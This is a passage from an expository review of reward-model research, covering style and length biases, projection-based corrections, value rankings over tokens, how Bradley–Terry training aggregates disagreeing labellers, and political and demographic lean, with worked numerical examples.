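RM-Bench applies the idea to correctness. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code, each with a good and a bad response. In chat, GPT-4o wrote both responses and people checked that the bad one contained a factual error. Every response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Comparing each version of the good response with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the good response has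 the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the bad response is the more elaborate one.

Hard accuracy alone can mislead, because a model that dislikes elaborate answers will do well on it. A simple calculation uses easy and hard accuracy together. Suppose that correctness moves the gap between two scores by $c$ and a more elaborate style moves it by $s$, and that everything else adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

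$$\text{easy} = \Phi(c + s), \qquad \text{normal} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{hard} = \Phi(c - s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Skywork's 2024 model scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones. This implies $c + s = 1.23$ and $c - s = -0.09$, so $c = 0.57$ and $s = 0.66$. Style mattered about 1.15 times as much as correctness.

The last column below gives this ratio. The accuracies in the first four rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), as reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

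| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style ÷ correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 1.36 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.15 |
| Nemotron-4 reward model (340 billion parameters) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.70 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −0.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.83 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 0.45 |
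| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 0.26 |
| The same model with a 40-million-pair dataset | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 0.13 |

The ratios are rough because they combine four subjects of very different difficulty, but the same $c$ predicts each model's normal accuracy to within about four points. SOLAR has the best hard accuracy of the four 2024 models only because it gives higher scores to plainer answers.

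The best open reward models have become much better at this test. In 2024, Liu and colleagues could fairly say that many reward models were closer to style preference models, and Skywork's model got only 28.4% of the hard maths comparisons right. A year later, its successor got 86.5% of all hard comparisons right. The models improved mostly by detecting errors better. Between the two Llama models, $c$ rises from 0.57 to 1.49, while $s$ falls only from 0.66 to 0.39.

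This doesn't apply to every recent reward model. *Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, trained Gemma 2 9B on the 2024 Skywork data as a baseline and got a hard accuracy of 42.4% (a ratio of 1.40). The data therefore seem to matter more than the year of training. The base model matters too, since the 8B Qwen and Llama versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 differ by 16 points on hard comparisons despite going through the same training process.

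Separate outputs for correctness and verbosity don't solve the problem by themselves. Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores from the Nemotron-4 model and found that the correctness score separated good from bad responses in safety, but the two groups overlapped heavily in maths and code, so the correctness score missed many errors there.

### Newer models that penalise padding

Training that suppresses the preference for length can go too far. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the Allen Institute's model and a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a smaller network. They took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had Llama-3.1-8B expand them to an average of 477 words. They measured how often each model scored the expanded correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length.

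The table compares the effect of this padding, in percentage points, with two correlations between score and length. The first is across all responses in RewardBench 2. The second is calculated across 64 responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The last column shows the effect of padding after Fein and colleagues removed the length direction.

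| Model | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within a prompt | Effect of padding | Effect after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Allen, Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | −7.5 | −5.5 |

In the padding experiment, four of the five models give longer responses lower scores when the solution stays the same, although the first correlation between length and score is positive for all five. The Allen model has the third-highest correlation and the largest penalty for length. The positive correlations may arise because long responses in RewardBench 2 are better on average, or because they belong to prompts on which all responses get high scores.

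The DeBERTa model's apparent skill on padded solutions came entirely from a length shortcut. On solutions of ordinary length, it chose the correct one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Padding raised this to 83.7%, and removing the length direction lowered it to 46.6%.

The newer models' penalty on padded solutions may be partly justified, because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote them could have added mistakes or tedious repetition. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, Fein and colleagues also didn't put the short solutions through the same kind of rewriting, so the comparison includes any other effect of rewriting. Still, a reward model shouldn't score a correct solution below a wrong one because the correct one is long-winded.

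### Projecting a direction out

To remove a direction $v$, Fein and colleagues used the formula given earlier, $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, which is known as null-space projection. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (1, 2)$, the product $v \cdot h$ is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, and

$$h' = (1, 2) - 2.2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2) - (1.32, 1.76) = (-0.32, 0.24).$$

Nothing remains along $v$, since $0.6 \times (-0.32) + 0.8 \times 0.24 = 0$.

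If $v$ is the length direction, a longer version of the same answer might have the hidden state $h + v = (1.6, 2.8)$. Its projection is also $(-0.32, 0.24)$, so the two versions now get the same score. An answer that differed from the original along $v$ because it was more thorough would also get that score.

With a reward direction of $w = (2, 1)$, the shorter answer's score falls from 4 to −0.4 and the longer answer's from 6 to −0.4. Keeping $h$ and replacing $w$ with

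$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v = (2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

gives exactly the same scores, because $0.8 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 2 = -0.4$. Projection at the final layer therefore amounts to giving the reward model a different last row of weights. All the earlier layers continue to compute what they did before.

Putting an expression of doubt before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. Projecting out the hedging direction largely removed this penalty, leaving each model's average between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The effect also appeared on RewardBench 2, although the direction came from other datasets. Where the projection changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain (3.29 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.40).

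The results for position are mixed. Position here means where the correct option appears in the prompt's list of options, since reward models score one response at a time. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between A, B, C and D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy over the four positions. On maths questions, removal cut this from 27.7 to 4.3 points in the DeBERTa model but barely changed it in Skywork's Llama model (7.6 points before, 7.7 after). When the options appeared in a sentence, the same Skywork model was more accurate on maths questions with the correct option at one end of the list than at the other, and removal narrowed this gap from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

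Removal costs little accuracy on RewardBench 2. None of the removals, including one that combined several directions, cost the four newer models more than 1.9 points. (The formal test in the paper is more generous, since it allows a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.)

The benefits for newer models are also small in the setting closest to actual use. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the others changed by more than 0.2 points. When a length direction calculated from AlpacaEval responses was removed from the Allen model, its new choices on AlpacaEval won only 46.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with its original ones.

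### Biases that resist removal

Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, which a linear correction can reduce. They classify sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles as high-complexity biases, which it can't reduce. The evidence that sycophancy is high-complexity is the failed attempt to remove the agreement direction, which also reduced support for users who were right.

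To measure style, they calculated how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but the highest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model and Qwen2.5-7B. They suggest that reward models favour styles familiar from their training data. Familiarity can't explain the whole pattern, because the DeBERTa model's scores also correlate with Qwen2.5-7B's style, at 0.18, and that model dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. Perhaps responses that are especially probable under Qwen2.5-7B are just better on average. Like the early studies of length, this measurement is correlational and doesn't hold content fixed.

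Linear classifiers provide a second kind of evidence for the classification. For each bias, Fein and colleagues trained one on the final hidden states, removed the direction it used and trained another. If the bias lies along a single direction, the second classifier should do little better than chance (an AUC of 0.5).

| Property | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
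| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

These results don't support the classification very well. Style drops close to chance after one removal in four of the five models, much as length does, so by this test it belongs with the low-complexity biases. Unlike the other classifiers, the sycophancy classifier separates agreement with users who are wrong from agreement with users who are right. Its weak performance suggests that the final hidden state barely distinguishes the two, which would explain why removing agreement caused so much damage. This weak performance doesn't show that agreement itself has a complicated representation.

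### What remains after a shortcut is gone

Successfully removing a shortcut shows that the last layer represents it at least partly apart from the judgements a benchmark tests, but the rest of the score may still not be a judgement about values. For example, if a model gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for length and 1 for bold text, removing the effect of length still leaves the point for bold text.

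Ordinary tests can fail to show that a correction has moved a reward model from one shortcut to another. Suppose every long response in a test set uses bold text and no short one does. Moving the bonus from length to bold text would leave every score unchanged, though a long response without bold text would expose the difference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) proves more generally that a successful correction, a switch to another shortcut and an overcorrection can all produce the same results on the test distribution, even for someone who knows the true reward of every response there. In one of the paper's experiments, a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident and less accurate.

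Fein and colleagues interpret the preference that remains after they remove the hedging direction as one that depends on the model's true uncertainty. On MMLU, Skywork's Llama model originally scored a direct correct answer higher than a hedged one in almost every case. After the removal, it did so in 65.4% of cases where it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones, and in 33.7% of cases where it had not.

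A simpler explanation is that hedging makes scores less extreme. Suppose the average score is 0 and hedging halves every score. A correct answer that the model rates at 4 then falls to 2 when hedged, so the direct version scores higher. A correct answer that it wrongly rates at −4 rises to −2, so the hedged version scores higher. This produces the same pattern even if the model does not represent uncertainty.

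### When people want length or hedging

People sometimes want longer or hedged answers, so length and hedging aren't always shortcuts. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative. Hedging is useful when the answer is uncertain, and a reward model that ignored it would treat a guess the same whether it was presented as a guess or as a fact.

Fein and colleagues' results show that removing confidence directions from a reward model can destroy useful information of this kind. They added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, noted which version the model scored highest, and correlated that level of confidence with whether the model had ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones. In Skywork's Llama model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, while removing only half of the component along those directions left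 it at 0.353. In Skywork's Qwen3-8B model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386, so that model's preference for confident statements must have contained less information about whether its ranking was right.

Whether people want a property also depends on the prompt. In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) describe a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe for an essay. A bulleted list looks comprehensive but lacks the argument the student needs, although the same format may suit another request. Projection can't make this distinction because it replaces $w$ with the same $w'$ for every prompt. ArmoRM's verbosity correction also subtracts the same fraction for every prompt.

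A reasonable target is therefore the rate at which people choose the response with the property on the same pairs, which Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. For list formatting, their reward models already matched this rate. Both the models and people strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Training the models against lists raised the disagreement to 17.3%.

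## Whose values do the scores reflect?

A reward model's scores depend on who labelled its training data, but outsiders usually know little about those people. Researchers therefore use the scores to find out which answers and opinions the model favours, then compare these with the views of particular groups.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A reward model's vocabulary is small enough that researchers can score every token in it, though they can't score every possible paragraph. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score each token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers include word fragments, code and emoji. The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from four of the models, omitting slurs and repeated spellings.

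| Reward model | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | Hitler, murderers, massacres, ransomware |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination | .assertFalse, homosexuals, jihadists, .startswith |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination | opioids, cigarettes, Venezuela, racism |
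| ArmoRM | love, happiness, life, possibility, harmony | racism, terrorists, Democrats, Republicans |

Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to some spelling of "love". The two GRM models come from the same developer, but the one built on Llama favours freedom and opportunity, while the one built on Gemma favours love and wonder. Christian and colleagues later traced this difference to the base models.

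The bottom of each list looks more like a record of the training data. GRM-Llama3.2-3B's lowest-scoring answer is a command from software testing, which Christian and colleagues attribute to training for helpfulness. They think the violent words at the bottom of GRM-Gemma2-2B's list reflect training for harmlessness.

These rankings depend heavily on the bare one-word format. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens for others expected to raise the score. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LIFE" alone scored under 3.9, but it scored 9.4 with two asterisks (the Markdown code for bold text) before it and a full stop after it. A bare "felicity" scored 4.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that over 99% of people would prefer the punctuated "LIFE". The added marks raised the score of "LIFE" by more than 5 points, while "felicity"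 and "miracle" differ by only 0.6.

### Low scores for words that name groups of people

In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, only one token scores lower than "homosexuals". GRM-Gemma2-2B gives a plural noun for Black people about the same score as "killers". "Homosexuals" and the noun for Black people are each about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token for their model. The oddness of answering the question with a group of people can't explain scores this low, because most word fragments and pieces of code are odd answers too.

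A second question helps to explain them. Christian and colleagues also asked for "the worst thing ever" and added each word's score to its score for "the best thing ever". If a reward model simply treated these groups as bad things, their names should score well as answers to "worst". Instead, many are at the bottom of the combined lists, next to swear words and code. GRM-Gemma2-2B's bottom twenty also include "Germans", "Whites" and "Asians". This model seems to penalise almost any mention of an ethnic group in answer to either question.

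Christian and colleagues plausibly suggest that the network learns to penalise the names of minority groups because those names appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that labellers reject. The network learns to favour longer answers in the same way. A policy trained on such scores could learn to avoid mentioning these groups, an effect Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure.

The size of the penalty in ordinary answers is unknown, because a one-word answer gives the reward model no context for telling a hateful mention from a friendly one. Researchers could measure it by changing only the name of the group in a full, harmless answer.

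Both "Democrats" and "Republicans" are among ArmoRM's twenty lowest-scoring tokens, so the model appears to penalise the subject of party politics rather than one of the parties.

### "Best", "worst" and common words

Christian and colleagues also report a framing effect. Using words rated for emotional tone from −5 to +5, they measured how steeply the score changed with tone among positive words and among negative words. For "best", the slope was steeper among positive words in nine of the ten models. For "worst", it was steeper among negative words on average, although only five models showed this. They compare the result with a human bias in which people focus on the attractions of two holidays when choosing one, but on the drawbacks when cancelling one.

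The comparison seems strained. Choosing one of two holidays is the same decision as cancelling the other, so people are inconsistent if their preference changes with the wording. But asking for the best thing and asking for the worst thing are different questions. A good reward model has little reason to score "war" and "boredom" differently as answers to what the best thing is, since both are plainly wrong, but it should score them differently when the question is about the worst thing.

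The combined scores also show that the two questions aren't simply opposites, since "depends" and "subjective" score well on both. Several of these models therefore reward a non-committal answer to either question. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking labellers which answer is better, never which is worse, leaves reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. That would matter for safety, but their experiment doesn't vary the labelling question, so it doesn't test this explanation.

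Common words tend to score higher than rare ones. Christian and colleagues liken this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have often seen. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten models gave common words significantly higher scores.

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
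|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

For "best", tone explains most of the effect. The models score "best" and "greatest" almost identically, so finding the effect in two models for one word and five for the other suggests that it is weak and near the threshold of significance. For "worst", the effect remains in most models. It may be left over from pretraining, as Christian and colleagues suggest, or it may arise because a familiar word is usually a better one-word answer than an obscure one.

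### Comparison with a crowd's rankings

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and asks which they rank higher. The site turns these choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data cover 7,530 items and about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users. (The paper also gives the number of items as 7,350, but only 7,530 fits its average of 479 comparisons per item.) The ten reward models scored each item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

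Christian and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose the crowd ranks love, water, pizza, war, and a model ranks love, pizza, war, water. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two (water and pizza, water and war), so $\tau = (4 - 2)/6 = 0.33$.

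For the ten reward models, $\tau$ averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. An average model therefore ordered about 64% of pairs the same way as the crowd, compared with 50% for random rankings. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the crowd.

The crowd ranked "Universe" first, "Gravity" seventh and "Breathing" about sixteenth, while the models' average ranks for all three were around 320. Most models put affection or imagination first, and five put "Unconditional love" first. Christian and colleagues suggest that networks trained on text miss something about embodied experience. The difference in wording is a simpler explanation, since visitors deciding what to "rank higher" may choose what human life depends on.

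The largest gaps concern sex and race. The crowd ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th and "Black people" about 202nd, while the models' average ranks were 5,913 and 6,591. "Black people" is a neutral phrase, so the hostile overtones of some plural nouns can't fully explain the low scores in the token search. Comparing the ranks of several ethnic groups would show whether the models penalize some more than others.

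The crowd represents people in general poorly. Its members chose to visit the site, they could upload their own items, and the data don't record who they were. Without data on individual users, researchers can't split the crowd in half and measure how well one half predicts the other, so it's unclear how high $\tau$ could reasonably be.

A more serious problem is that the prompts are very unlike the training data. Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons of "Sliced bread" with other candidates for the greatest thing ever, so training does little to determine these scores. The top item was "Sports bra" for one of the GRM models and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM. Such results are weak evidence about how either model scores the answers a chatbot would actually give.

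### How one score combines people who disagree

Even if labellers were perfectly representative, someone would have to decide how to combine their conflicting judgements into a single score. In practice, the loss function determines how they are combined. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. It proves that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that each answer wins.

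Suppose there are three answers. Of the labellers, 55% rank them a, b, c, and the other 45% rank them b, c, a. These are the shares of labellers who prefer the answer in each row:

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

Answer b gets the highest score, although a majority prefers a to b and a would also beat c in a vote.

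The reason lies in the loss function. At its minimum, the scores $r$ satisfy

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

for every answer $i$, where $p_{ij}$ is the share of labellers who prefer $i$ to $j$. The wins that the model predicts for each answer must add up to its actual wins. Adding $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to both sides, for a comparison of the answer with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every answer. An answer with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

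In the example, if c's score is set to 0, a scores about 0.99 and b about 1.52. The model then predicts that 63% of people prefer b to a, when only 45% do. b scores higher only because c was included, even though nobody ranks c first. If the developers had compared only a and b, a would have scored higher.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the network can fit any set of scores. Real datasets often contain only one pair of answers for each prompt, so the result probably applies best to broad kinds of answer, such as refusals or bulleted lists.

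Putting b first is defensible, since everyone ranks it first or second and 45% rank a last. Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone, which is a more troubling limitation. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else, the average effect is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = +1.2$ points, but 80% of labellers choose the answer that leaves it out.

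The labels would be the same if the grant were worth only 0.1 points to the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone. Regression on ratings would recover that ranking if people rated answers on a common scale. But it would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

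The Borda count can also give labellers a reason to lie. If the 55% in the example falsely rank the answers a, c, b, the average for b falls to 0.45 and the average for c rises to 0.5. Answer a then comes first with 0.55, which is what this group wanted.

### Predicting the disagreement

Hidden context can also come from the labellers' instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half of the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and half are about which is more harmless, but the reward model's input doesn't indicate which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of these prompts for which the harmful answer scored higher than a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the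 percentage of comparisons in the helpfulness test set on which the reward model agreed with labellers.

| Training data and scoring | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half, ordinary score | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness half, ordinary score | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both halves, ordinary score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, normal distribution, scored by its mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
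| Both, normal distribution, scored by its 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Both, categories, scored by the mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Both, categories, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The last four rows show their remedy, which is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Dorka's model learns such a distribution from ratings, but this one learns it from comparisons. In the simpler version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

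$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score values.

A developer can then favour answers that few people would find terrible. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is $2 - 2.33 \times 2 = -2.66$, far below the refusal's $1 - 2.33 \times 0.5 = -0.17$.

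The models did detect the conflict between the two sets of instructions. In the version with normal distributions, the answers explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the combined data. The rest is the model's estimate of the variance due to hidden context. The improvement on jailbreaks comes entirely from scoring by the 1st percentile, since both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model when scored by the mean.

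This remedy wouldn't help the poorer students in the admissions example. For an answer that mentions the grant, the low end of the distribution reflects the richer students' annoyance, so scoring by the 1st percentile would again leave the grant out. Predicting the disagreement helps developers notice a conflict, but they still have to decide whose preferences should count.

### Political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both, with instructions to keep them similar in style and length. All three open reward models they tested gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, and *Large Means Left* (2025) reports the same pattern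 for language models. But the three reward models also had different training data, so size may not explain the difference.

Labellers' politics might explain this lean, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and three sizes of the Pythia language model. They removed the few examples with political content, but 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size still leaned left. A simple model based on short word sequences showed a similar lean on only one dataset, so differences in wording probably don't explain most of the effect.

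The political lean depends on the topic. In Fulay and colleagues' regression for the open reward models, left-leaning statements have an advantage of 1.37 points on climate change, while right-leaning statements have an advantage of about 0.1 points on taxation. These figures add the general lean to the adjustment for each topic.

On climate change, the reward models may prefer left-leaning statements partly because they are more accurate, if the right-leaning ones contradict established science. Accuracy is a less convincing explanation for labour unions, the topic on which the reward models trained on facts leaned furthest left. The origin of the lean is unclear, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have introduced biases into the statements. For example, it may have written more persuasive statements for the left. Researchers could test this with pairs written by committed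 supporters of each side. They could also train the same Pythia models on randomly shuffled labels to see how much of the lean was there before the models learned anything about truth.

### Which groups' opinions match the scores?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents on 493 questions. Each model scored every answer option, and Elle used a softmax to turn the scores into percentages, treating them as the shares of a population that chose each option. A model's alignment with a group is 1 if these percentages match the group's actual answers and 0 if they differ as much as possible.

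The seven models ranked 60 demographic groups in similar orders, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.67. They best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some groups over others.

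The measure itself may produce much of this pattern, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 between two options. A reward model that scores the less popular option 0.1 points higher yields percentages of 47.5 and 52.5, for an alignment of 0.875. A reward model that scores the more popular option 3 points higher yields about 95 and 5, for an alignment of 0.65. The model with nearly equal scores gets the better result even though it ranks the less popular option first. Scales differ enormously between reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an average occupational bias of 26.975 points for one model and 0.002 for another, and warns against comparing such numbers.

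Nearly indifferent models would also match any divided group more closely than a group whose members mostly give the same answer. This could explain why people with extreme political views rank low in model after model. To check, researchers could measure how well each group matches a baseline that gives every option the same percentage. If the groups ranked in much the same order, the correlation of 0.67 would show little about values.

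Elle also tested for stereotypes by following a context with a stereotyped sentence, a sentence that contradicts the stereotype or an irrelevant sentence. UltraRM consistently scored the stereotyped sentence highest, while three other models scored all three sentences about equally. The models date from 2023, so their failure to score irrelevant text lower may partly reflect limited ability.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested newer models in a similar way. Across 16 reward models, the more strongly a model preferred the sentence contradicting the stereotype to the stereotyped one, the less it preferred the stereotyped sentence to an irrelevant one ($\rho = 0.63$). Both measures include the score of the stereotyped sentence, so some correlation is automatic. But three highly ranked models didn't prefer the stereotyped sentence to the irrelevant one. As with the low scores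 for names of groups, the penalty for sensitive text is large enough to push it to the level of nonsense or below.

Elle tried three ways of correcting a mismatch by describing the intended user in the prompt, such as adding a short biography. The descriptions had only small effects, and in most cases the scores matched the target group better without them. Language models seem to respond much more to such cues. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that the answers of six language models moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. If newer reward models respond as little to these descriptions as the ones Elle tested, developers who want the scores to reflect a particular group will have to change the preference data instead of the prompt.

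## Do independently trained reward models come to represent the same values?

Two reward models that each score 90% on a benchmark must agree on at least 80% of its pairs, because each gets only 10% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. Most of this agreement is on pairs where both models match the benchmark's labels. Only their mistakes could show that they have anything else in common, since models that tended to fail on the same pairs would agree more than 82% of the time.

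Reward models can also agree on questions that have no answer key, for example by ranking love above freedom as the greatest thing ever. They can also have the same internal geometry, so that responses close together in one model's hidden states are close together in the other's. Agreement of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. Two networks with identical hidden states rank all responses in opposite orders if one has the reward direction $w$ and the other has $-w$. Two networks can also give identical scores even if their hidden states differ in every direction perpendicular to $w$.

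### Ten models ranking the same things

Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models with the EloEverything crowd. The models had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.55 with each other, so a typical pair of models put about 78% of item pairs in the same order, compared with about 64% for a model and the crowd.

The models weren't very independent, however. All ten started from versions of Llama 3 or Gemma 2, and at least five, three from Skywork and two GRM models from another developer, were trained on Skywork's preference data.

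Christian and colleagues used each model to rank every token as a one-word answer, then calculated the correlation $\tau$ between the rankings for each pair of models. They predicted these correlations from whether the two models had the same base model, the same developer, a similar number of parameters and a similar rank on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each factor predicted the correlations when used alone, but when all four were used together, leaderboard rank accounted for nearly all the predictive power. The best regression kept only rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), and it explained 80% of the variance.

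In their 2026 paper on inherited biases, Christian and colleagues cite a different figure from the same analysis, attributing 27% of the variance to the base model. That figure probably comes from a regression on base model alone, which would make the two numbers compatible. Base model and rank overlap heavily in this sample. The models ranked 2, 3 and 5 are all Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, and those ranked 10, 11 and 12 are all Llama models with 8 billion. A regression on base model alone attributes all the variance the two factors share to the base model, while a regression on both attributes most of it to rank.

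It's doubtful that rank itself explains how similar the models are. Christian and colleagues suggest that rank captures how well the models match a common external objective, but models with similar ranks can fail on completely different questions. In this sample, they also tend to share a base model, a size and probably some training data. If the regression included each model's perfect correlation with itself, rank would look more predictive still, because it is the only factor that always differs between two different models. Ten models are too few to separate these explanations.

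### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) examined one difference between the models in detail. Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns a person's own goals (freedom, success, ability), from communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers took words that experts had assigned to each category and had the same ten reward models score them as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked for the best thing, in various wordings, and half asked for the worst.

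When ranking words for the best thing, models built on Llama placed agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models placed communion words higher. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the distributions are normal, the two groups overlap a lot, and a random result from the higher group beats a random result from the lower group about 61% of the time.

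The Llama models favor agency only relative to the Gemma models. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral concerns. The table shows which family ranked each kind of word higher.

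| Words | Asked for the best thing | Asked for the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

A model that valued loyalty more than another model should rank loyalty words higher as answers to a question about the best thing and lower as answers to one about the worst. The Gemma models rank these words higher in both cases, so they seem to give them higher scores for either question. The results for authority and sanctity have the same problem. For agency, communion and care, the difference between the models' rankings reverses when the question changes from best to worst, which makes a difference in values much more plausible.

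### The difference between two language models as a reward

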